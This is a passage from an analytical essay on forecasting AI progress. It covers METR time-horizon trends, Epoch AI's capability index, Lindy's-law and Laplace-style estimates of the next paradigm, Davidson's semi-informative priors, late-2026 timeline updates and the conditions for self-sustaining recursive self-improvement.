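| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the best reached up to 27 hours, whereas at the old pace they would have reached a little over seven. The comparison is rough, because METR replaced many of its tasks in between. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), acknowledged that even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

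The growth rate rose, but it seems to have stayed about the same during 2026, since the post *METR Time Horizons* had already reported the faster pace early in the year. The record looks more like a shift from one exponential to a faster one than a growth rate that keeps rising.

Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a similar picture. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how they built it from 1,324 scores, which came from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

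score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%, and a describes how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's questions varies. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took different tests can then share one scale, as long as enough other models took both.

The researchers looked for a change of pace among the best models and found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Their formula for converting capability into time horizons gives doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months for these rates, close to METR's old and new figures. Some agreement is expected, because they fitted the formula to METR's data.

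The test for a change of pace is also unreliable. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. The acceleration they measured in the real data, 1.95 times, fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set. They recommend using the test alongside other evidence, as a prompt for further investigation.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not how much better, so they can't settle whether progress is speeding up. Suppose four successive models score 10, 20, 30 and 40. If real capability is the square of the score, their capabilities are 100, 400, 900 and 1,600. The models rank in the same order either way, but their scores rise by equal steps while their capabilities rise by larger and larger ones.

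This problem affects time horizons less than index points, because an hour is a natural unit and a shorter doubling time is a real change in the quantity measured. Lewis's point still applies to interpreting time horizons, since nobody knows whether moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as moving from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks.

The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured inside Anthropic began later, in October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research. METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of it after the change of pace that Epoch AI found, so if both results are right, Anthropic's models were improving about 3.7 times as fast as the best models did in 2023. METR also warned that progress from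 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case part of the latest speed-up would be a return to a more normal pace.

### What reasoning models changed

Many people credit the faster pace since 2024 to reasoning models. These models first learn to predict text, then go through reinforcement learning, in which they work through problems at length and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

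Ho and colleagues call the switch to reasoning models a paradigm shift. Every model that set a new record on their index after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and another colleague separately estimated that the switch was worth as much as ten times more compute in pre-training, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

OpenAI has since published the pre-training loss of its own models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the small change is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

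The timing fits less well. The change of pace that Epoch AI found came about five months before o1, so something else, such as better data, may have started the acceleration. The test, which often detects accelerations where none exist, could also misdate a real one by a few months. Ho and colleagues also found that extending the earlier trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly.

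Greenblatt thought that companies might scale up reinforcement learning so fast that models would handle eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress without causing a discontinuity, whereas most of the changes of pace in AI Impacts' records came with one.

Whether the new slope lasts depends partly on why it became steeper. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes half the compute, the company can only double it. The post on time horizons forecast a slowdown for this reason, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had already raised the possibility.

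METR's latest doubling time shows no slowdown. One reason may be that pre-training has started to improve again. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss figures began to fall with GPT-5.3 and were much lower by GPT-6.2. A 2025 forecast that assumed pre-training would stop improving would have missed this.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that this decline in loss explains the company's recent results in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he says the groundbreaking results began when the loss reached about 0.76. If he is right, this is another case of steady improvement with a sudden visible effect once it passes a threshold, like the early aircraft that got faster for years before one could cross the Atlantic. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss was necessarily the cause, since nearly everything about the models was improving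 at the same time.

Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason was a breakthrough because it opened a new line of work. It did not replace the existing paradigm, since reasoning models are still Transformers that first learn from text. Researchers who want a new paradigm for AGI do not regard these models as one. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics.

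METR's time horizons are based mostly on tasks of that kind. In its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. METR has only just added such tasks, so there is no trend line yet to show whether progress in judgement has sped up too.

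## Whether past breakthroughs can date the next one in AI

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016), but it took forty. In 1995, in the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, treat this success as an exception, since most earlier AI forecasts were poor.

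Russell and Norvig were extending a measured trend. Chess had an agreed rating scale and the champion's rating was known, so they only had to work out when computers' ratings would pass it. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, reviewed research on technology forecasts and found that short-range forecasts were generally more accurate than long-range ones, and that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones. In AI, forecasts based on an explicit model were more accurate than those based on intuition.

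Researchers have no agreed scale for measuring progress toward human-level AI. METR's time horizon is probably the closest thing to one, but nobody knows what length of task would correspond to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, are unsure whether any finite time horizon would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers.

Predicting a breakthrough is harder still, because there may be no trend to extrapolate until it happens. A forecaster can count past breakthroughs and assume they will keep coming at the same rate. This works if the rate is stable, the list of past breakthroughs is unbiased, and the forecaster knows how many more are needed. Seismologists come close to meeting these conditions, since instruments record every large earthquake and the long-run rate on a fault changes very slowly, but AI forecasters don't clearly meet any of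 them.

### Alexander's argument from age

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues against the common view that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that it does need one, and estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which don't wear out, such as books or technologies, will last about as long again as they already have. By this rule, the Transformer, which is nine years old, should have an equally important successor in about nine years, and modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, should have one in about sixteen.

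The rule also gives probabilities. Suppose that a paradigm is *a* years old and that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. The chance that a successor comes within the next *x* years is

x / (a + x)

The Transformer is nine years old, so a successor will arrive within three years only if the Transformer is already in the last quarter of its life, which has a 25% chance. For deep learning, the chance of a successor reaches 25% in a little over five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take about that long, so needing a new paradigm is no reason to rule out AGI by the early 2030s.

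Breakthroughs also take time to apply, and the Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander answers that companies spent most of that time scaling up and have now built the computers. He thinks that if somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

This is plausible, because a new scale-dependent innovation could show its full value almost at once on computers of that size. But the laboratories would have to recognise it first, and its value may not show in small experiments. The innovation might also need different data, as LeCun's world models probably would, or run badly on chips tuned for Transformers.

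Alexander also argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, after which progress resumes. This is hard to reconcile with Lindy's law. If one of those proposals works, the wait will last only months, and the Transformer's age doesn't help predict it. If none of them works, the wait could last decades, and idle computers won't shorten it much.

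Alexander considers the objection that the easiest ideas are found first. He says that fields attract more researchers as they mature, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has attracted them at an unprecedented rate. He therefore treats the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait. Bloom and colleagues' results are consistent with a roughly constant pace, since growing effort has offset growing difficulty in several fields. They don't show effort growing faster than difficulty, which Alexander needs for a shorter wait.

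### One date and nothing else

Alexander's formula is a special case of a much older rule. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is how often it has risen so far. If something has happened S times in N trials, his rule of succession puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

(S + 1) / (N + 2)

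After three sunrises in three days, that is 4/5.

The rule gives inconsistent answers when events can happen at any time, because the length of a trial is arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the chance of another quiet decade is 67%. If a trial is a year, it is 52%. They solve the problem by assuming a Poisson process whose arrival rate could be of any size. The chance that no event occurs in the next t years is then

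(1 + t/T)^(−S)

where T is the time since the first event on the forecaster's list and S is the number of events on it. If the list contains only the Transformer, S is 1, T is 9 and the formula is the same as Alexander's. His 25% is therefore a reasonable figure for somebody who knows one date and nothing else about AI.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. In 2018, when the Transformer was one year old, the rule would have given a 50% chance of an equally important successor within a year and an 89% chance of one by 2026, but by Alexander's own account none has come.

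The rule of thumb "about as long again" could describe the median wait or the average. Alexander treats nine years as the median, and the average wait is then infinite, because the formula allows for a few extremely long waits. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, instead states the law in terms of the average, with a thing's expected remaining life proportional to its age. If the Transformer's expected remaining life equals its age, a, the chance that it has no successor within x years is (a/(a + x))², and the chance of a successor within three years rises from 25% to 44%.

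The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection to predictions of this type. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and later became known for using its age at that time to predict how much longer it would stand. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves argues that Gott should have started from his existing beliefs about how long such walls last and simply ruled out lifetimes shorter than eight years. Gott's rule holds in general only for someone who doesn't know the present age, and who therefore can't use the rule to predict anything.

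For the Transformer, Caves would advise starting from the lifetimes of comparable AI paradigms and ruling out those under nine years, which requires a list of such paradigms.

### Counting Alexander's landmarks

Alexander provides one, though he doesn't calculate a rate from it. His landmarks on the road to modern language models are:

- neural networks, in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with intermediate layers, in 1967
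- modern deep learning, in 2010
- the Transformer, in 2017
- training on human feedback, which made chatbots possible, in 2022
- reasoning models, in 2024

Between 1967 and 2024, four new landmarks appeared in 57 years, or 0.07 a year. If landmarks follow a Poisson process with that rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is 1 − e^(−0.35), or 30%. Counting from 2010 instead gives three new landmarks in 14 years, or 0.21 a year, and raises the chance to 66%.

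These figures are for a single breakthrough. If AGI needs more than one, the chance of getting them all within five years falls quickly:

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within five years, at the rate since 1967 | Chance within five years, at the rate since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 66% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 9% |

Alexander's argument is about one new paradigm, and nobody knows whether one is enough. Needing three instead of one would change the forecast more than switching between the two arrival rates.

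The two rates differ because all four landmarks came in 2010 or later. If they had fallen at random between 1967 and 2026, the chance of that would be about 1 in 200. So either breakthroughs have become more frequent or the list leaves out older ones. Both are probably true, since far more people work on AI than in the 1970s, but we can't tell from the list how much each contributes.

The list omits backpropagation, which was popularised in 1986 and still trains nearly all neural networks, and the LSTM, which dates from 1997. Adding both raises the chance of another landmark within five years from 30% to 41% at the 57-year rate. Removing the 2022 and 2024 entries instead, on the view that they are applications of the Transformer, lowers the chance to 16%. Reasonable edits to one short list can therefore produce estimates anywhere from 16% to 66%.

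This list is crowded with recent events, as is Kurzweil's milestone chart. Alexander is tracing the ancestry of today's models, so he describes the last few steps in the most detail. It is also too early to know which recent entries will prove important, so an idea from 2024 that will lead nowhere may still look like a landmark.

Ending the count in the year of the latest landmark also inflates the rate. Extending the count to 2026 without adding any landmarks lowers the 66% to 61%.

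One way to avoid choosing landmarks is to count something more numerous. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, together with counts of AI papers. They modelled AI's history as several S-curves added together, one for each wave:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the height of a wave, mᵢ is the year it grows fastest and wᵢ sets how quickly it rises. They estimate that the present wave grows fastest in about 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 "if no fundamental technological innovation emerges". They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

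That condition assumes away the question. Each wave has its own three numbers, which a forecaster can estimate only once the wave has begun, so the model can't predict when the next one will start. The same method applied in the early 1980s would have shown a wave of rule-based programs but not deep learning. The number of AI systems is also a poor measure of their capability, which METR's measurements show improving faster since 2024.

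### Treating AGI as an event that hasn't happened

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, doesn't use a list of breakthroughs. He asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they have been isolated since the field's founding conference in 1956 and know only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. The only event to count is AGI itself, so the number of steps leading to it doesn't matter.

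With one trial a year and 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving the next year, and a 20% chance of arriving between 2021 and the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this approach because in 1956, before anyone had tried, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Starting with odds that high leaves the estimate too high even after 64 failures.

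He therefore replaces the 50% with a chosen starting probability, 1/N. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year, after n years of failure, is

1 / (N + n)

Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which implies a 50% chance of success within about the first 300 years. By 2020 the yearly chance had fallen only to 1 in 364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. That chance is 9% with N = 100 and 1% with N = 1,000.

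He chose N by looking at how long comparable efforts had taken. One comparison group is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. He lists 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. Another group is technologies that transformed work. He calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and says he chose the groups because they gave him a usable number.

The results also depend on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in researchers' total work to date, the central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8%, because the field is growing so fast that many trials fit into a few years. If it is a percentage increase in the compute used for the largest systems, the estimate is 15%. Davidson combined these versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and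 a 20% chance by 2100.

Readers of Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work, raised a good objection. We know AGI is hard partly because people have failed to build it, so lowering the starting probability for difficulty and then again for the failures may count the same evidence twice. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. He conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range of starting probabilities.

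Another reader, commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of complaint by saying that the trials are only a device for spreading probability over time. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances from these models were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model.

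The most serious problem, as Davidson says himself, is that the method leaves out what forecasters know about current AI systems. In the version that counts calendar years, the six years without AGI since the end of 2020 lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to under 3%, even though AI systems improved enormously over that period. The method counts those years only as six more failures to develop AGI. It gives a sensible starting point for somebody who knows nothing about today's models, but almost every forecaster knows a good deal about them.

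### Whether the dispute is really about history

Fisher and Severini would probably expect these calculations to disagree, since they trace disputes about AI's future to beliefs about history that technical expertise can't settle. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Some people on each side are certain, while others speak only of probabilities. They argue that every position depends on answers to three questions that scientific proof can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how much history is relevant to a forecast, and whether technological growth will speed up, hold steady or stall.

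Fisher and Severini's best example is the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis, who drew opposite conclusions from much of the same data. They are also right to doubt that surveys can settle such disputes neutrally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on expert surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but in the most recent one only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who attend conferences on AGI are more likely than others to expect it.

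Their thesis is weaker for forecasts a few years ahead. Whether a machine is truly intelligent matters little to a forecast of what work it will do. The direction of technological growth is partly an empirical question, and Fisher and Severini cite Bloom and colleagues' measurements of research productivity as evidence on it. They also repeat testable claims about AI, such as the claim that models trained on AI-written text would degrade. This can happen, but developers now use large amounts of carefully made synthetic text to improve models. In November 2026, a group of forecasters changed its dates by a year or more because of one measurement, with no sign that its members had changed their minds about history.

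Fisher and Severini also observe that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and governments that expect it race to build it first. This complicates Alexander's point about compute. The computers that would speed up the next paradigm's progress exist largely because investors believed earlier forecasts. If those investors lose confidence, the growth in compute that many forecasts assume could stop.

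### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known failed forecast in AI is Simon's claim that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The claim was less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving machinery and dealing with others face to face. The technical claim was still wrong by decades.

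Outside AI, Time's February 1966 essay *The Futurists* forecast that by 2000 machines would produce so much that everyone in the United States would be, in effect, independently wealthy. It predicted that non-working families would have an income of $30,000 to $40,000. Gizmodo's *What to do with all this leisure time?* converts the upper figure to nearly $250,000 in 2007 dollars.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
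|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any human work | 1980 | Still not true in 2026 |
| I. J. Good, 1962: machines that improve themselves will transform science | About 1978 | Wrong |
| Time, 1966: machines will make all Americans, in effect, independently wealthy | 2000 | Wrong |
| 27% of computer scientists surveyed in 1972: human-level AI within 20 years | 1992 | Wrong |
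| 42% of the same group: human-level AI will take more than 50 years | After 2022 | Right |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995: a program will overtake the human chess champion | 1997 | Right |

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, repeatedly changed his forecast of when an "ultraintelligent machine" would be built. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years.

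The survey gives a fairer picture of the period than the famous quotations do. Its 67 respondents worked in or near the field, and nearly three-quarters of them thought human-level AI was more than twenty years away. John McCarthy, who named the field, said in 1977 that it needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that this would take between five and 500 years. That range is too wide to plan around, but it reflects the uncertainty of waiting for an unknown number of breakthroughs.

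Time made a different kind of mistake in a 1965 cover story on computers. In a later review, the magazine found that it had been right to expect computers to become as much a part of everyday life as the telephone, but wrong to expect them to greatly reduce working hours. Its writers had misjudged what people would do with the gains from computers.

Sceptics made mistakes too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program beat him. Past forecasters were generally too optimistic about AGI, but their record doesn't show how far off today's forecasters are, because none of the early ones had a measured trend in general ability to work from.

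### Why forecasts moved in late 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward several of the group's forecast dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of its *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates barely changed in August.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply changed their forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance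 that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by METR's report that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

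They then estimated the date again in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extension of staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

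All four methods extend measured trends to a threshold, as Russell and Norvig did with chess, rather than counting breakthroughs. The chess threshold was the champion's published rating, but here the forecasters had to estimate how good a superhuman researcher would be. Much of the data also comes from the same company over the same few months, so the methods' rough agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent estimates would be.

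Two of Google DeepMind's founders also expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". According to Digg, Shane Legg in late November put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg had given even odds by 2028 in a 2023 interview, so his estimate has changed much less than the AI Futures Project's. Neither report includes a calculation that others could check.

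Not everyone who took METR's report seriously accepted the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks many people were correcting earlier mistakes, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar speed-up for months. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier estimates of doubling times were fairly close to METR's, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

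Anthropic's redactions make the report hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which says the missing evidence could have helped its competitors. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. The article also describes the people raising the alarm as a small circle, many of whom know one another. When they shorten their forecasts in the same fortnight, they are mostly reacting to the same document.

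Forecasters outside that circle still disagree widely. Ord recorded that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expected the full automation of remote work in 2045. Amodei's forecast, like those of Legg and the AI Futures Project, can be tested by the end of 2027, while Erdil's will take nearly two decades to test.

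## Whether AI that does research raises the rate of breakthroughs

Forecasters who extrapolate from past breakthroughs assume that people will keep making them, and the number of people who can grows slowly. Bloom and his colleagues found that many fields have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady. AI could break this pattern, because it may become the first technology to supply its own researchers. Raising and training a scientist takes about twenty-five years, but a company can run as many copies of a program as it has chips for.

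MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. For now AI's contribution is small, so its growth hardly affects the total. If people supply 100 units of research effort, growing 4% a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year, the total rises from 101 to 114 in the first year (13%), to 208 in the second (83%) and to 1,112 in the third (434%). MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that growth like this would bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

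The example treats a unit of AI work as interchangeable with a unit of human work. It also measures effort rather than discoveries, which might get harder so quickly that even a tenfold rise in effort wouldn't speed them up much.

### The condition for acceleration that sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps with coding to AI that builds its successor alone, so the paper focuses on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

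They state the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If making today's training methods 1% better leads researchers to find improvements 0.8% faster, the elasticity is 0.8.

Better methods affect the search for further improvements in two ways. Researchers can build on them, but have also used up some of the easiest ideas. Better methods also make AI more capable, and more capable AI can do more of the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

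(effect of existing methods on finding new ones) + (effect of better methods on AI's capability × effect of AI's capability on finding new methods) > 1

The threshold is one because a growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level. If methods become twice as good and researchers then find exactly twice as much improvement each year, the growth rate stays the same. If they find less than twice as much, the growth rate falls.

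For chips, the estimate by Bloom and his colleagues implies that existing methods have an effect of about 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues say this effect is well below one in traditional industries generally. AI differs only because of the expression in the second pair of brackets.

As a made-up example, suppose the effect of existing methods is 0.6 and 1% better methods make AI 2% more capable. If 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.15% faster, the effect through better AI is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. If it finds them 0.25% faster, the effect is 0.5. In each row below, the efficiency of training methods first doubles after one year, and the numbers of people and chips stay constant.

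| Effect of existing methods | Effect through better AI | Total | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 0.6 | 12 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 6 months |

In the last row the doubling times shrink towards zero, and efficiency would become infinite after about fifteen years. Roodman fitted the same hyperbolic growth to world output, and his B equals the total minus one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, that in finite systems some obstacle normally slows such growth long before it becomes infinite, turning the curve into an S-curve. They say nobody knows when that would happen with automated AI research, which has only just begun.

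AI can also speed progress up a great deal without reaching the threshold. If people and chips keep growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − total), so raising the total from 0.6 to 0.9 makes it four times as high. Progress would still depend on these outside inputs and would slow if they stopped growing, but a forecaster looking a few years ahead might not be able to tell it from self-sustaining progress.

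Full automation doesn't guarantee that the total exceeds one either. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. By this condition, there would be no explosion if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues then tried to put real numbers into the condition. They rearranged it into three factors that must multiply to more than one:

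return to research × gain in research productivity per point of capability × points of capability gained from better methods

The return to research compares the growth of training efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, which makes the return 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency has been worth about 6.5 points. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

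No one has measured that gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues infer it by comparing productivity at two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known study found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The best model's score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point.

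The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they also cite a METR survey of technical workers who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation with those figures gives a much weaker loop:

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How many times stronger the effect would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 7 |
| Twofold | 4% | 3.4 |
| Fourfold | 9% | 1.7 |

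In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam separately estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The lowest survey figure gives a shortfall in that range, so the gap between Naam's estimate and that of Cunningham's group may depend largely on how far to trust what staff say about their own productivity. All of these figures probably overstate how much AI speeds up research, because they measure how much faster people finish their own tasks, and research also depends on compute for experiments.

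But the estimate could also be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and the condition concerns the latest point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, enough to pass the threshold.

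The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that training efficiency triples each year, a 2024 estimate. Ho has since put the improvement from all stages of training at about tenfold a year. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is rising that quickly, each unit yields less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

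So the shortfall of 9% against 15% is too uncertain to show whether the loop is weak or nearly strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The list of missing measurements is more useful, especially what laboratories spend on AI research agents and what share of the technical progress those agents produce.

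### People, compute and data

Even if the total passed one, it might not stay there, because the loop needs things that better AI doesn't automatically supply.

Human labour might be the first bottleneck. If AI did 80% of the work on a research project instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, the project would take a fifth as long, and making AI better at its share would not shorten it further. The 20% could be choosing which idea to pursue, which researchers often call taste. Improvements to AI would speed up research a lot at first, but their effect would then shrink towards zero until AI learned to do the remaining part too.

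Experiments need compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went into experiments. A thousand AI researchers sharing the chips used by a hundred human researchers would spend much of their time waiting, though they might choose their experiments better. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, but the results are inconclusive.

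Training compute can also be a limit, because much of AI's past progress came from innovations that depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, but quality adds nothing once it exceeds the amount of compute. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. A method of quality 1,000 still gives 100, so if AI systems doing research discovered one, capability would stay at 100 until compute increased.

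Data could run short. Much of AI's past improvement came from better training text, but filtering old text better gives a gain only once, and AI now learns many skills from practice tasks that have to be specially built. AI may be able to build these tasks itself, though, and researchers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones.

Money loosens some of these limits. More capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips and data. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion this year on AI infrastructure and related projects. This is a feedback loop too, but companies need years to build chip factories and power stations. Local opposition can also stop construction, as it did with at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

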